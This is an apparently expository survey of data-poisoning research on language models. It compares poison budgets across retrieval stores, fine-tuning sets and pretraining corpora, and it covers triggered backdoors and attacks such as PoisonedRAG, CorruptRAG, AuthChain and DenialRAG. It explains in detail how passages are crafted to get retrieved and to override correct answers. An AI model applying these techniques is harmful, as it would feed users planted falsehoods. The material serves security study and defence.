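# How much poisoned data it takes to corrupt a retrieval store, a fine-tuning set or a pretraining corpus

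## What a poison budget is and how it is measured

Data poisoning means planting text in the data a language model uses, to change what the model writes. A model's answers depend on the text its developers trained it on and, in many products, on documents that a search component fetches after the user asks a question. Outsiders can add to both, since anyone can edit Wikipedia or put up a web page, and some training examples come from outside contractors.

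Researchers often describe how difficult a poisoning attack is by how much text it takes. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, changed the answers to most of their chosen questions by adding five short texts per question to a searchable collection of 2,681,468. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a hidden behaviour in models of several sizes with 250 documents, although the largest model trained on about 260 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The two figures count different objects, which serve different purposes, and the teams judged success by different rules, so the figures don't show that the searchable collection is fifty times easier to corrupt.

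### Three places to put a poisoned text

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in building a language model. The model predicts each next token in a huge body of text, mostly from the web. A token is a word or part of a word, so "poisoning" might be split into "poison" and "ing". When a prediction is off, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the right token more likely next time. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to attacks on AI systems from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites an estimate of 11 trillion training tokens for a model with 520 billion weights. A poisoned document in the pretraining corpus goes through the same procedure and slightly changes the weights. Deleting the web page it came from does not reverse that change in a model that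 has already trained on it.

Fine-tuning continues adjusting the weights on a far smaller and usually more carefully chosen set of examples. It is part of post-training, which covers all training between pretraining and release and also includes preference training (learning from people's choices between answers) and reinforcement learning (strengthening outputs that earn a high score). Each fine-tuning example is typically a request paired with the response the developer wants. A bank building a customer assistant might use a few thousand of these pairs. An attacker who supplies some of the pairs writes the responses in them. Here too the result is stored in the weights, which are the same for everyone who uses the fine-tuned model.

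In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches a collection of texts, the retrieval store, for material on the user's question, then gives the model both the question and what it found. The system stores and fetches text in units called passages, for example one paragraph on a museum's opening hours. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), who introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each.

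The retriever is the component that fetches passages from the store. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) defines it as a function that takes a question and a corpus and returns *k* texts, where *k* is far smaller than the corpus. In the common design, encoders turn the question and each passage in the store into lists of numbers called embeddings. The retriever then scores each passage by how similar its embedding is to the question's, for instance by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. For a question about museum hours, it should score the museum paragraph above one about the swimming pool. The model receives only the *k* best-scoring passages, called the top-k, so with *k* = 5 it receives five passages out of millions. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) describes essentially the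 same sequence.

A poisoned passage in the store therefore changes no weights. It has no effect until someone asks a question for which it ranks in the top k, and even then the model may still answer from the other passages or from what it learned in training. Once an administrator removes the passage, the system cannot retrieve it for the next question. Lewis and colleagues presented this as an advantage of the design, since a developer can update the system by replacing the store, without retraining the model.

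Because of this difference, some researchers would not strictly count the corruption of a store as poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues define a poisoning attack as interference with a model during training. They separate control of the training data from control of the resources that a model reads at run time, and they list "knowledge base poisoning" under indirect prompt injection, which means slipping manipulative text into material that a model processes on somebody else's behalf. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) also counts only attacks on training. The distinction is sound, but the same web page can end up in both a retrieval store and a pretraining corpus, and the wider sense of the word is more useful for comparing what attackers have to supply.

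### Backdoors and the attack success rate

Much of the research on poisoned training concerns backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour learned in training that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a model might write in English but switch to German whenever its prompt contains a certain odd trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues used a similar language switch in some of their experiments. Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor because the testers do not know which trigger to try.

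The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test questions or prompts on which the attacker gets the intended output. If he aims at 100 questions and gets his answer to 90 of them, the ASR is 90 percent. Fendley and colleagues write it more generally. A success function *F*, which the attacker defines, assigns each test output a value between 0 (failure) and 1 (success), and over *n* tests

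ASR = (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ) / n

The choice of *F* matters a good deal. One question in Zou and colleagues is about the chief executive of OpenAI, with "Tim Cook" as the false answer. They count a success if the false answer appears anywhere in the reply, so a reply that mentions Tim Cook only to deny the claim would also count. This rule needs a manual check, and they compared the automatic scores with their own reading of the replies.

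### The four parts of a budget

A poison budget is the smallest amount of poisoned text needed to achieve a given goal at a given success rate. To compare two budgets, readers need to know each one's unit, goal and success threshold, and when it was measured.

A poison budget can be counted in items (passages, examples, documents) or in tokens. Zou and colleagues report needing hundreds of tokens in total for each question. The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues average 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000. The second attack is fifty times larger than the first in items and something like a thousand times larger in tokens. The number of items matters more to someone who has to get each page past a moderator, while tokens are the more natural measure of the poison's share of training.

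Attackers' goals vary more than the units used to measure poison budgets. An attacker may want to change the answer to one question, in which case the budget is counted per question. Zou and colleagues targeted ten questions in each round of their experiments and used five texts for each, or fifty texts per round. An attacker may instead want a trigger to cause a certain behaviour, and then a single batch of documents serves for every prompt that contains the trigger. Or the attacker may want the model to repeat a general false belief, such as that a certain medicine is harmless, to anyone who raises the subject in any wording, without a trigger. These goals differ in reach, which is the set of questions, users and systems that one successful attack affects, and the number of documents alone does not indicate reach.

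The success threshold is the level above which researchers count an attack as successful. It need not be an ASR. For the 250-document figure, Souly and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger and measured perplexity, which is roughly how improbable a text is, token by token, to a language model. They counted the attack as a success if a poisoned model's output had a perplexity more than 50 higher with the trigger than without it. That increase can't be converted directly into a percentage of wrong answers.

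Two studies that both report an ASR may give the model different numbers of attempts. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports the same test runs as both Pass@1 and Pass@32. By the usual convention, Pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt and Pass@32 is the chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeds. If a backdoor fires on 5 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 32 is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81 percent. The same amount of poison in the same model would then meet an 80 percent success target under Pass@32 but fall far short of it under Pass@1.

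The measured success of an attack also depends on when it is tested. People seldom use a model straight after pretraining, and the post-training that comes first may weaken or erase the poison's effect. Fendley and colleagues define persistence as the ASR that remains after a later change to the model, written ASR(δ(*M*)), where *M* is the poisoned model and δ is the change, such as further fine-tuning or a defence. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* follows good practice by reporting success separately after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning on example responses, a round of preference training and a round of reinforcement learning. The 250-document figure was measured at the pretraining stage. Souly and colleagues chose the gibberish behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, and they say they did not assess whether backdoors survive realistic post-training.

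Retrieval attacks have a version of this problem, though they involve no training. Zou and colleagues test a store that consists of the original texts plus the poisoned ones, but a working store changes from week to week. Editors revert pages and new passages arrive on the same subject, so a poisoned passage that ranked fifth on Monday may rank ninth by Friday, and a system that fetches the top five passages (*k* = 5) would no longer retrieve it. The budget needed for an attack to work for a year would probably differ from the budget needed for one day, perhaps by a lot.

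Experiments may not find the "smallest" amount in the definition, because experimenters test only a handful of amounts. Souly and colleagues trained their main models with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and Zou and colleagues used five texts per question by default. A success at 250 shows that 250 is enough under those conditions, but the true minimum could lie anywhere between 250 and the largest amount that failed, and a cleverer attacker might succeed with less.

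### Count and fraction

Any of these amounts can also appear as a share of the whole. The poison count is the absolute number of poisoned items. The poison fraction, which Fendley and colleagues call the poison rate, is that number divided by the size of the entire dataset or store, including the poisoned items. The same count can give very different fractions, depending on the size of the dataset or store.

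| Clean texts in the store | Poisoned texts | Poison fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.4975% |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 0.0005% |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.4975% |

The attacker writes the same amount of poison in the top and middle rows, but the fraction is almost a thousand times smaller in the middle row. To keep the fraction the same as in the top row, the attacker in the bottom row has to write a thousand times as much. Growth of the store therefore protects its owner very well against an attack that depends on the fraction, but not at all against one that depends on the count. Finding out which kind a given attack is takes experiments that vary the amount of clean text while keeping the poison fixed, or the other way round.

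The fraction measures how hard the poison is to find by spot checks, which the count does not. If the owner of the small store reads 100 texts at random, he has about a 41 percent chance of finding at least one of the five poisoned ones. In the large store, the chance is about one in 2,000. This may partly explain why some authors, as Fendley and colleagues note, have used "stealthiness" to mean a low poison fraction, while others use it for poison that is hard to detect by any means.

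Fractions also need more care in the reading than counts do. Suppose that the clean texts in the small store run to 100 tokens each and the poisoned ones to 300. The poison is then 0.5 percent of the texts but nearly 1.5 percent of the tokens. The denominator can shift as well. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), the experimenters set the amount of poison as a multiple ε̂ of the *clean* tokens, so that the share of the whole is

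ε = ε̂ / (1 + ε̂)

The correction is trivial when ε̂ is 1 percent, because poison then makes up 0.99 percent of the total. It matters more when ε̂ is 50 percent, because poison then makes up only a third of the total.

A published fraction is little help in estimating an attacker's workload unless the size of the dataset is also given. For example, 0.1 percent of a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples is ten examples, which one person could write in an afternoon. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, 0.1 percent is a billion tokens, or nearly 600,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used.

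## How a few passages change one answer

In the PoisonedRAG attack, Zou and colleagues planted five passages for each question, or about one in 500,000 of the texts in the store. The retriever passed on only five texts, so the planted passages made up nearly everything the model read before it answered. The attack depends on getting passages into that small set. Other researchers have since cut the number of planted passages from five to one.

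### Two conditions for a poisoned passage

In symbols, the retriever's score for a passage *T* and a question *Q* is

S(*Q*, *T*) = Sim(f(*Q*), g(*T*))

where f and g are the encoders for questions and passages, and Sim is the similarity of the two embeddings. Genuine and poisoned passages compete for the same *k* places. A new passage doesn't change the score of any other passage. To reach the model, it only has to beat the one that ranked *k*-th before it arrived.

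Suppose *k* is five and the five best genuine passages on a museum's opening hours score 0.82, 0.80, 0.77, 0.74 and 0.71. A poisoned passage that scores 0.75 takes fourth place, and the passage with 0.71 drops out. Five poisoned passages that score above 0.82 push out every genuine one. The attacker has to outscore only a handful of passages on the same subject, so the millions of passages on other subjects hardly matter.

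Zou and colleagues derived two conditions from this set-up. The retrieval condition requires the poisoned passage to rank in the top k for the target question. The generation condition requires the model to give the attacker's chosen answer when it reads the passage, which they checked by giving a model only that passage. A passage can easily meet one condition and fail the other. Text that just repeats the question will score very high in retrieval but contains no answer. A convincing false paragraph may rank below the top k because its wording differs from the question's.

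They therefore built each passage from two parts, one for each condition. GPT-4 wrote the false text, which was about 30 words long and took between one and three attempts per passage on average. The other part, meant to get the passage retrieved, depended on what the attacker knew. In the black-box setting, he can neither inspect nor query the retriever, so this part follows the wording of the question. In the white-box setting, he has the retriever's weights, which anyone can get if the retriever is publicly released, and he can adjust the text to raise its retrieval score. In both settings, he cannot read the store or query the model that answers the questions.

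### Results with five passages per question

The main experiments used three public question sets, each with its own store. Natural Questions has 2.68 million texts and HotpotQA has 5.23 million, both from Wikipedia, while MS-MARCO has 8.84 million from web pages. HotpotQA's questions often need facts from more than one article. Zou and colleagues drew 100 closed questions (ones with a short factual answer, such as a name or a date) from each set and had GPT-4 make up a wrong answer to each. They planted five passages per question and set *k* to five. Google's PaLM 2 answered the questions.

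The table gives the black-box ASR, followed in brackets by the share of the five retrieved texts that were poisoned.

| What the attacker plants | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval part only | 3% (100%) | 6% (100%) | 2% (100%) |
| False text only | 69% (48%) | 100% (99%) | 57% (36%) |
| Both parts | 97% (96%) | 99% (100%) | 91% (89%) |

On Natural Questions, the retrieval part alone filled all five places, but the model gave the chosen answer only 3 percent of the time because the passages contained no false text for it to repeat. False text alone filled about half of the places and succeeded on 69 percent of the questions. Both parts together succeeded on 97 percent. The team also tried nonsense strings that an algorithm had tuned to make a model give the false answer. None of these strings reached the top five, and the attack succeeded on 2 percent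 of the questions.

HotpotQA is an exception. False text with no retrieval part succeeded there on every question, and the retriever ranked almost all of it in the top five. HotpotQA questions tend to be long and to name several people or things, so a paragraph that answers one probably repeats most of its words anyway. The retrieval condition still applies, but on questions like these the attacker may meet it without adding text for that purpose.

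Some of the successes behind the 97 percent ASR replaced one wrong answer with another, which is presumably easier than replacing a correct one. Before the attack, the system correctly answered 70 percent of the sampled questions from Natural Questions, 80 percent from HotpotQA and 83 percent from MS-MARCO. The automatic scoring adds a smaller error. When the researchers read GPT-4's replies to the Natural Questions sample themselves, they counted 92 percent as successes, compared with 97 percent under the automatic match.

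The results changed little with the choice of model or retriever. Across eight models, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Vicuna, the black-box ASR ranged from 88 to 99 percent, and with two other retrievers it stayed at 83 percent or higher. A store of 21 million passages gave similar figures. Attackers who knew the retriever's weights did not do consistently better than those who knew only the question. The white-box ASR with PaLM 2 was 97, 94 and 90 percent on the three sets.

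The attack succeeded somewhat less often against more elaborate systems. Self-RAG trains the model to decide when to use retrieved texts and to criticise its own drafts, and CRAG adds a small evaluator that grades the retrieved texts. The black-box ASR on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO was 77, 87 and 73 percent against Self-RAG, and 78, 76 and 74 percent against CRAG. Both methods filter for relevance, so they can let through a poisoned passage on the right subject. The ASR was lowest against a search agent, a model that runs several searches in a row before answering, at 72, 58 and 52 percent. An agent writes its own search terms, such as the name of a television series and a season number, instead of searching for the user's whole question. Passages matched to the user's wording probably rank lower in such searches, although Zou and colleagues give no retrieval figures for the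 agent to confirm this.

They also asked the poisoned system 1,000 other questions. It retrieved planted passages for 0.3 percent of them, and none of the answers changed. Five passages therefore changed the answer to one question with almost no effect on others.

### Why the budget follows k

If the attacker plants *N* passages for a question and all of them outscore the genuine ones, the poisoned share of what the model reads is

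share = min(*N*, *k*) / *k*

The share grows with each passage until *N* reaches *k*. Further passages cannot reach the model, because the retriever returns only *k*. Zou and colleagues found the same pattern in the ASR. With *k* set to five, the ASR rose as they planted up to five passages, then levelled off.

They also measured the effect of the poisoned share by itself, bypassing the ranking and choosing how many of the five texts given to the model were poisoned. The black-box results were as follows.

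| Poisoned texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The number of passages an attacker needs therefore depends on the success rate they want. On Natural Questions, two passages are enough for 75 percent and four for 90 percent, if they all rank in the top five. The well-known figure of five is the value of *k* in the experiment, which the researchers took from the original RAG work of Lewis and colleagues.

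Raising *k* while *N* stays at five adds genuine texts to the retrieved set and lowers the ASR. On HotpotQA, it fell from 99 percent to 41 percent when the system retrieved 50 texts, about a tenth of them poisoned. Planting more passages raised it again. The system's owner also pays for the longer input on every question, while the attacker writes the extra passages once.

When one of the five retrieved texts is poisoned, the attack succeeds about 50 percent of the time, far more than the text's 20 percent share, probably because many of the genuine texts do not contain the answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had GPT-4o-mini judge the five texts retrieved for each of 50 questions from Natural Questions. For most questions, fewer than three of the five supported the correct answer. The retrieved set may therefore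 include only one or two texts that contradict the poisoned one, and sometimes none.

PoisonedRAG clearly works better when the poisoned texts outnumber those with the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that it works only then, which seems too strong, given success rates of around half with a single poisoned text. An attacker who wants to do without a majority has to write a different kind of passage.

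### One passage per question

Zhang and colleagues ran PoisonedRAG with one passage per question against four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o. In the black-box setting, the attack succeeded 52 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the model and the question set. The retriever placed the passage in the top five at least 97 percent of the time. One passage is therefore enough to meet the retrieval condition, and the other four mainly help with the generation condition by displacing genuine texts and repeating the false answer.

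Four newer attacks try to get the same result through the content of a single passage. In CorruptRAG, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker presents the correct answer as out of date and his own as the latest finding. He needs to know the correct answer, which he can usually get by asking the system beforehand. On the same four models, CorruptRAG had a success rate of 84 to 98 percent with one passage per question. The rate stayed about the same when the researchers raised the number of retrieved texts from 5 to 30, even though the added texts were genuine.

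In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) designed an attack, AuthChain, to overcome two reasons why a lone poisoned passage fails. Models tend to give an answer that several of the retrieved texts share, and to keep to what they learned in training. The AuthChain passage covers every element of the question and the links between them, while a genuine text often covers only some. The attacker also adds made-up endorsements from institutions, with recent dates, to outweigh the model's training. The average attack success rate over six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3) was 87.0 percent on HotpotQA, 81.5 percent on MS-MARCO and 77.8 percent on Natural Questions.

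One-passage PoisonedRAG was 21.7 to 36.7 points behind in the same tests, although the retriever found its passages slightly more often. This again suggests that the gain came from how the model used the passage after retrieval. The HotpotQA result also matters in practice because one might expect questions that combine several facts to be harder to corrupt with one text.

*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tests an attack passage of at most 100 words that names the correct answer, rejects it and gives an invented reason why earlier sources had it wrong. Naming the correct answer could remind the model of what it learned in training, but the attack still succeeded 86 to 94 percent of the time on Mistral-7B, a small open model. Removing only the denial lowered the average success rate across four models and the three question sets from about 75 to 58 percent.

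The same team tested dilution more directly than anyone before them. They always gave the model the poisoned passage and varied the number of genuine texts beside it from none to 19. On Mistral-7B the ASR was 87 percent with the poisoned passage alone and 93 percent with 19 genuine texts. On Llama 3.1-8B it went from 86 to 83 percent. Cutting the poisoned share from 100 percent to 5 percent therefore had almost no effect, and the position of the passage among five texts also made little difference. These results suggest that the budget depends on *k* for attacks that work by repetition, but may not for a passage that addresses its contradiction with the genuine texts. Both models are small and old, and stronger ones may respond differently to 19 texts that contradict the poisoned one.

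In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) use a passage that gives the previously accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and lists several authorities who supposedly accept the new, false one. Against four models with four to eight billion weights each, the ASR was 86 to 91 percent on Natural Questions, 74 to 80 percent on HotpotQA and 61 to 63 percent on MS-MARCO. One-passage PoisonedRAG reached 22 to 46 percent in the same tests.

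These figures are weak evidence about stores with millions of passages. Apart from one test with up to 100,000 passages, Lu and colleagues searched small samples: 115 to 127 genuine passages for Natural Questions, 200 for HotpotQA and 9,139 for MS-MARCO. They added 100 poisoned passages to each, one per question. In the Natural Questions sample, poisoned passages made up almost half of the store and, on average, almost half of the top five results, including some written for other questions. So although the attack used one passage per question, the model often read more than one poisoned text. The researchers warn against treating their results as measurements on the full stores. They also ran each test only once and claim no statistical significance for ToxicRAG's lead of 0 to 11 points over the best rival attack.

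### Retests on newer models

The models that Zou and colleagues attacked in 2024 are obsolete, and so are most of those in the 2025 papers. A newer model might notice a false passage more readily, or it might follow its context more faithfully and do worse. The models in ToxicRAG are too small to settle this. The best evidence comes from Zhurekbay and colleagues, who ran several one-passage attacks on eight models, including GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash, with the same three question sets, *k* = 5 and no defence.

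The next table averages their results over the three question sets for five of the models. The last row is for a cruder attack, in which the planted text pushes the model towards the false answer without an argument.

| One-passage attack | Mistral-7B | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 67% | 34% | 54% | 41% | 43% |
| AuthChain | 85% | 52% | 63% | 38% | 44% |
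| CorruptRAG | 77% | 46% | 84% | 79% | 52% |
| DenialRAG | 90% | 52% | 69% | 40% | 52% |
| Direct assertion | 49% | 45% | 94% | 55% | 37% |

Zhurekbay and colleagues divide their eight models into a cheaper group and a "frontier" group, and every attack did worse on the frontier group. DenialRAG fell the most, from 83.5 to 53.2 percent, and AuthChain fell from 73.9 to 49.3 percent. CorruptRAG fell only from 76.5 to 64.7 percent, and one-passage PoisonedRAG from 54.7 to 42.8 percent.

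Resistance did not improve steadily with each new model. GPT-4o, a 2024 model in the frontier group, resisted most of these attacks better than GPT-5.2 did. DenialRAG succeeded 52 percent of the time on GPT-4o, 69 percent on GPT-5.2 and 40 percent on GPT-5.5. The ranking of the attacks also varies by model, with direct assertion the strongest on GPT-5.2 and the weakest on DeepSeek-V4-flash. An attacker who doesn't know which model is in use can't be sure of picking the best passage for it.

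CorruptRAG looks like the attacker's safest choice among these, with a success rate of 79 percent on GPT-5.5 and as much as 91 percent on the HotpotQA questions. The researchers suggest that a model can check a flat contradiction against what it learned in training, and a stronger model presumably does so more reliably. That knowledge is less help when the passage presents the correct answer as outdated, because the model would need to know whether anything has changed since its training ended. Users want retrieval to supply such updates, so a model that refused all of them would be of little use. The explanation fits the figures, but the team did not test it separately.

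Attack success rates in this retest are also lower than in the original papers, even for the same model. Zhang and colleagues measured 85 to 89 percent on GPT-4o for the version of CorruptRAG that a language model had rewritten into ordinary prose. Zhurekbay and colleagues measured 36 to 57 percent for the same version and model. Part of the gap may come from the choice of questions, since the later team kept only those that the system answered correctly before the attack, which removes the easiest targets. Whatever the cause, a gap this large means that attacks can be compared reliably only within one study, and that a drop from 90 percent in a 2025 paper to 50 percent in a 2026 paper is weak evidence that models have improved.

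A single passage per question still changes between two-fifths and nine-tenths of the answers on the newest models in these studies, depending on the attack and the model. An attacker who is content with half of his target questions still needs only one passage for each. It is less clear how many he would need to reach 90 percent. Direct assertion reached that level with one passage on GPT-5.2, but no attack averaged 90 percent on GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek-V4-flash. Neither of the 2026 studies tested more than one passage per question. Five would probably do better than one, since they could leave no genuine text in the top five, but we can't estimate how much better from the 97 percent that PoisonedRAG achieved with PaLM 2.

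## How store size and the rest of the pipeline change the passage count

To be retrieved, a poisoned passage only has to outscore the *k*-th best genuine one, which scored 0.71 in the museum example. Adding ten million passages on football and tax law would almost certainly leave that score unchanged, while adding a dozen pages about the museum's hours could raise it. A question is therefore not necessarily safer in a store of 20 million passages than in one of 20,000, even though five poisoned passages make up a far smaller share of the larger store.

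### An idealised calculation

A simple calculation gives an idea of how slowly the bar rises with store size, under assumptions that no real store meets. Suppose that the scores of the genuine passages are independent draws from one Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). A larger store then has a higher top score only because it has more draws. The chance that a single draw lies more than *t* standard deviations above the mean is very roughly e^(−t²/2), so among *n* draws about *n* · e^(−t²/2) lie that high. The best score should be near the point where this number falls to one:

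*n* · e^(−t²/2) = 1, which gives *t* = √(2 ln *n*)

| Genuine passages | Best score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 |
| 20,000,000 | 5.8 |

The formula overestimates the bar by 0.4 or 0.5 at these sizes, but the error is nearly the same in each row, so the differences between rows are about right. Going from one million passages to 20 million raises the bar by half a standard deviation. The owner would need 10²⁴ passages to double the bar from its level at one million.

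Real stores depart from the formula in both directions. Passages cluster by subject, so the ten million on football and tax law would all score low together and raise the bar by less than the formula predicts. The best genuine passages, however, score high mainly because they are about the question, rather than by chance. A hospital that adds a second set of guidelines on the same diseases could therefore raise the bar by more than predicted while hardly enlarging its store. The effect also depends on the attacker's margin. If a poisoned passage repeats the wording of the question and scores 0.90, raising the bar from 0.71 to 0.75 makes no difference to it.

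### Tests on stores of different sizes

Zou and colleagues repeated the PoisonedRAG attack on a copy of English Wikipedia from December 2018, cut into 21,015,324 passages. They kept the same target questions and again planted five passages for each. For the Natural Questions sample, the black-box attack success rate was 95 percent, compared with 97 percent in the original store of 2.7 million texts. The rate rose from 99 to 100 percent for HotpotQA, whose original store held 5.2 million texts, and from 91 to 94 percent for MS-MARCO, whose original store held 8.8 million.

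The MS-MARCO figure rose in the larger store, and the poisoned share of the retrieved texts rose from 89 to 95 percent. The original MS-MARCO store of web pages probably holds more close matches to those questions than Wikipedia does. This fits the idea that the number of competing texts on the same subject has more effect than the total number of texts. However, the stores also differ in content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

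Lu and colleagues came closer to enlarging a single store. For 100 HotpotQA questions, they kept the relevant genuine texts and added random background texts until the store held 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 genuine texts. With one poisoned passage per question, the poison fraction fell from about 9 percent to 0.1 percent. The ASR of their attack, ToxicRAG, varied less over this range than CorruptRAG's. This evidence is weak because it comes from one run on one small model. It also tests only the easy part of the argument, since random background texts, like the passages on football and tax law, should have little effect.

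*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements, which show a real decline. The attacker takes a genuine passage on the question's subject, changes some of its words to raise its retrieval score, and has a language model add a sentence containing the false answer. The text has to stay fluent. Qian planted one such passage for each of 3,452 questions from Natural Questions, in stores built from samples of Wikipedia. GPT-4 judged whether the answering model, Llama 2 7B, endorsed the false answer.

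| Passages in the store | Poison fraction | Poisoned passage in the top ten | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.45% | 86.4% | 59.8% |
| 361,000 | 0.96% | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| 1 million | 0.35% | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| 5 million | 0.069% | 79.3% | 49.1% |
| 10 million | 0.035% | 77.8% | 46.2% |
| 21 million | 0.016% | 74.2% | 41.5% |

Each tenfold growth of the store lowered retrieval by about five points and ASR by about eight. The poisoned fraction shrank by a factor of 210, so if success had been proportional to it, ASR would have fallen nearly to zero at 21 million passages. Instead, the attack kept more than two-thirds of its ASR. If the score a passage needs to be retrieved rises with the logarithm of *n*, or more slowly, that would also produce a steady loss with each tenfold growth.

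Qian suggests that the ASR fell faster than retrieval because genuine texts dilute the influence of a poisoned passage even when it is retrieved. The difference may also arise because the model receives only the top five passages, while the retrieval figures count the top ten. A passage that slips from fourth place to eighth still counts as retrieved but no longer reaches the model.

PoisonedRAG lost almost nothing at 21 million passages, while Qian's attack lost 18 points between the smallest store and the largest. The difference probably comes from how far the poisoned passages outscored the genuine ones in retrieval. PoisonedRAG planted five passages matched to the wording of the question, while Qian planted one and gave up some of its retrieval score to keep the text natural. Allowing less fluent text, by raising the perplexity limit, lifted retrieval in the store of 361,000 passages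 from 84.6 to 87.9 percent. Lowering the limit cut retrieval to 76.3 percent. Store size will therefore matter more to an attacker whose text has to get past human readers.

The store's content can matter more than its size here too. Qian's attack had an ASR of 54.8 percent on the full MS-MARCO store of 8.8 million passages, compared with 46.2 percent on the Wikipedia sample of 10 million. The two tests use different questions, which may explain part of the gap.

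### What sampled stores leave out

Searching tens of millions of passages takes a lot of computation, so experimenters often work with samples. A typical sample keeps the genuine passages that the makers of a question set marked as relevant and drops most of the rest. Many of the dropped passages would rank highly even though nobody marked them, and these are the main competitors to the attacker's passages.

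In the main ToxicRAG tests, the Natural Questions sample held little more than one genuine passage per question, and at least one poisoned passage reached the top five every time. The MS-MARCO sample held about 91 genuine passages per question, and a poisoned passage reached the top five for only 66 percent of the questions. That rate is lower than PoisonedRAG's results on 21 million passages would suggest, even though the MS-MARCO sample had fewer than 10,000 genuine passages. However, the two papers used different attacks and retrievers.

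Qian's larger stores are also samples, except for the full MS-MARCO collection. Each combines a core of 361,000 passages, chosen partly because they are relevant or nearly relevant to the questions, with samples from all categories of Wikipedia. For stores of five million passages or more, Qian tested 1,500 of the questions, which leaves an uncertainty of 2 to 2.5 points either way. The downward trend is much larger than that, but its exact slope could differ in a store that grew naturally.

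### A large fraction can still fail

In *RAGuard*, Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) poisoned 5 to 30 percent of a small collection based on Natural Questions. With an ordinary embedding-based retriever and no defence, the attack success rate was 2.9 to 10.1 percent. In a PoisonedRAG run on Natural Questions, the poison made up about 0.002 percent of the store and changed nearly every target answer. Kumar and colleagues measured their highest success rate with 10 percent of the collection poisoned, a share some 5,000 times larger.

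The poisoned passages in *RAGuard* were weak because nobody tuned them to rank highly. A language model had rewritten genuine passages to include made-up facts, contradictions or faulty reasoning. A poisoned passage counted as a success only if it ranked above the correct one and misled the model. The retriever was also weak, placing the correct passage in the top five for only 28 percent of questions even in the clean store.

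These rates are also noisy. Each condition had only 33 to 190 questions open to attack, and the ASR was higher with 10 percent poison (10.1 percent) than with 20 percent (2.9 percent). The study therefore doesn't provide a reliable ASR for any particular fraction, but it does show that an attacker can fill a large part of a store and achieve little if the poisoned passages don't rank near the top for the targeted questions.

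### Chunking and reranking

The systems described so far fetch passages in one step. Many working systems also cut long documents into pieces before storing them (chunking), and they often run a reranker on the results. A reranker is a second model that processes the question together with each retrieved passage and scores how well the passage answers it. This is slower than comparing embeddings, so the reranker scores only the passages that the retriever has already picked.

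Chunking and reranking can each spoil an attack built for a simpler system. A chunk boundary may separate the words that get a passage retrieved from the false answer, and a reranker may put a passage with a high similarity score below one that answers the question more plainly. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, tested both steps together on six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. PoisonedRAG's attack success rate fell from 84 to 93 percent with retrieval alone, depending on the model and the question set, to 12 to 17 percent with chunking and reranking added. Joint-GCG, an attack that tunes its text against both the retriever and the answering model, succeeded 27 to 37 percent of the time with both steps added.

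The team measured the damage from chunking by dividing the retrieval score of a document's best chunk by the score of the whole document. With 128-character chunks, the median ratio for PoisonedRAG was 0.32. The researchers then designed an attack in which every piece of the document makes sense by itself, repeats the subject of the question and contains the false answer. They tuned it against a reranker similar to the target's. Its median ratio was 0.81 at the same chunk size, and its ASR with the full pipeline was 89 to 96 percent. When they tuned the text for retrieval only, the ASR on GPT-4o fell to 14 percent.

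Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), by contrast, tested 432 combinations of settings in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* and found that chunk size hardly mattered. The difference in chunk sizes probably explains the differing results. Pereira and colleagues used chunks of 512 or 768 tokens, each large enough to hold a short poisoned passage many times over. A chunk of 128 characters holds about 20 words, fewer than the false text alone in the original PoisonedRAG attack. Chunking seems to hurt attackers mainly when the chunks are shorter than their passages, and they can respond by writing shorter or more self-contained passages.

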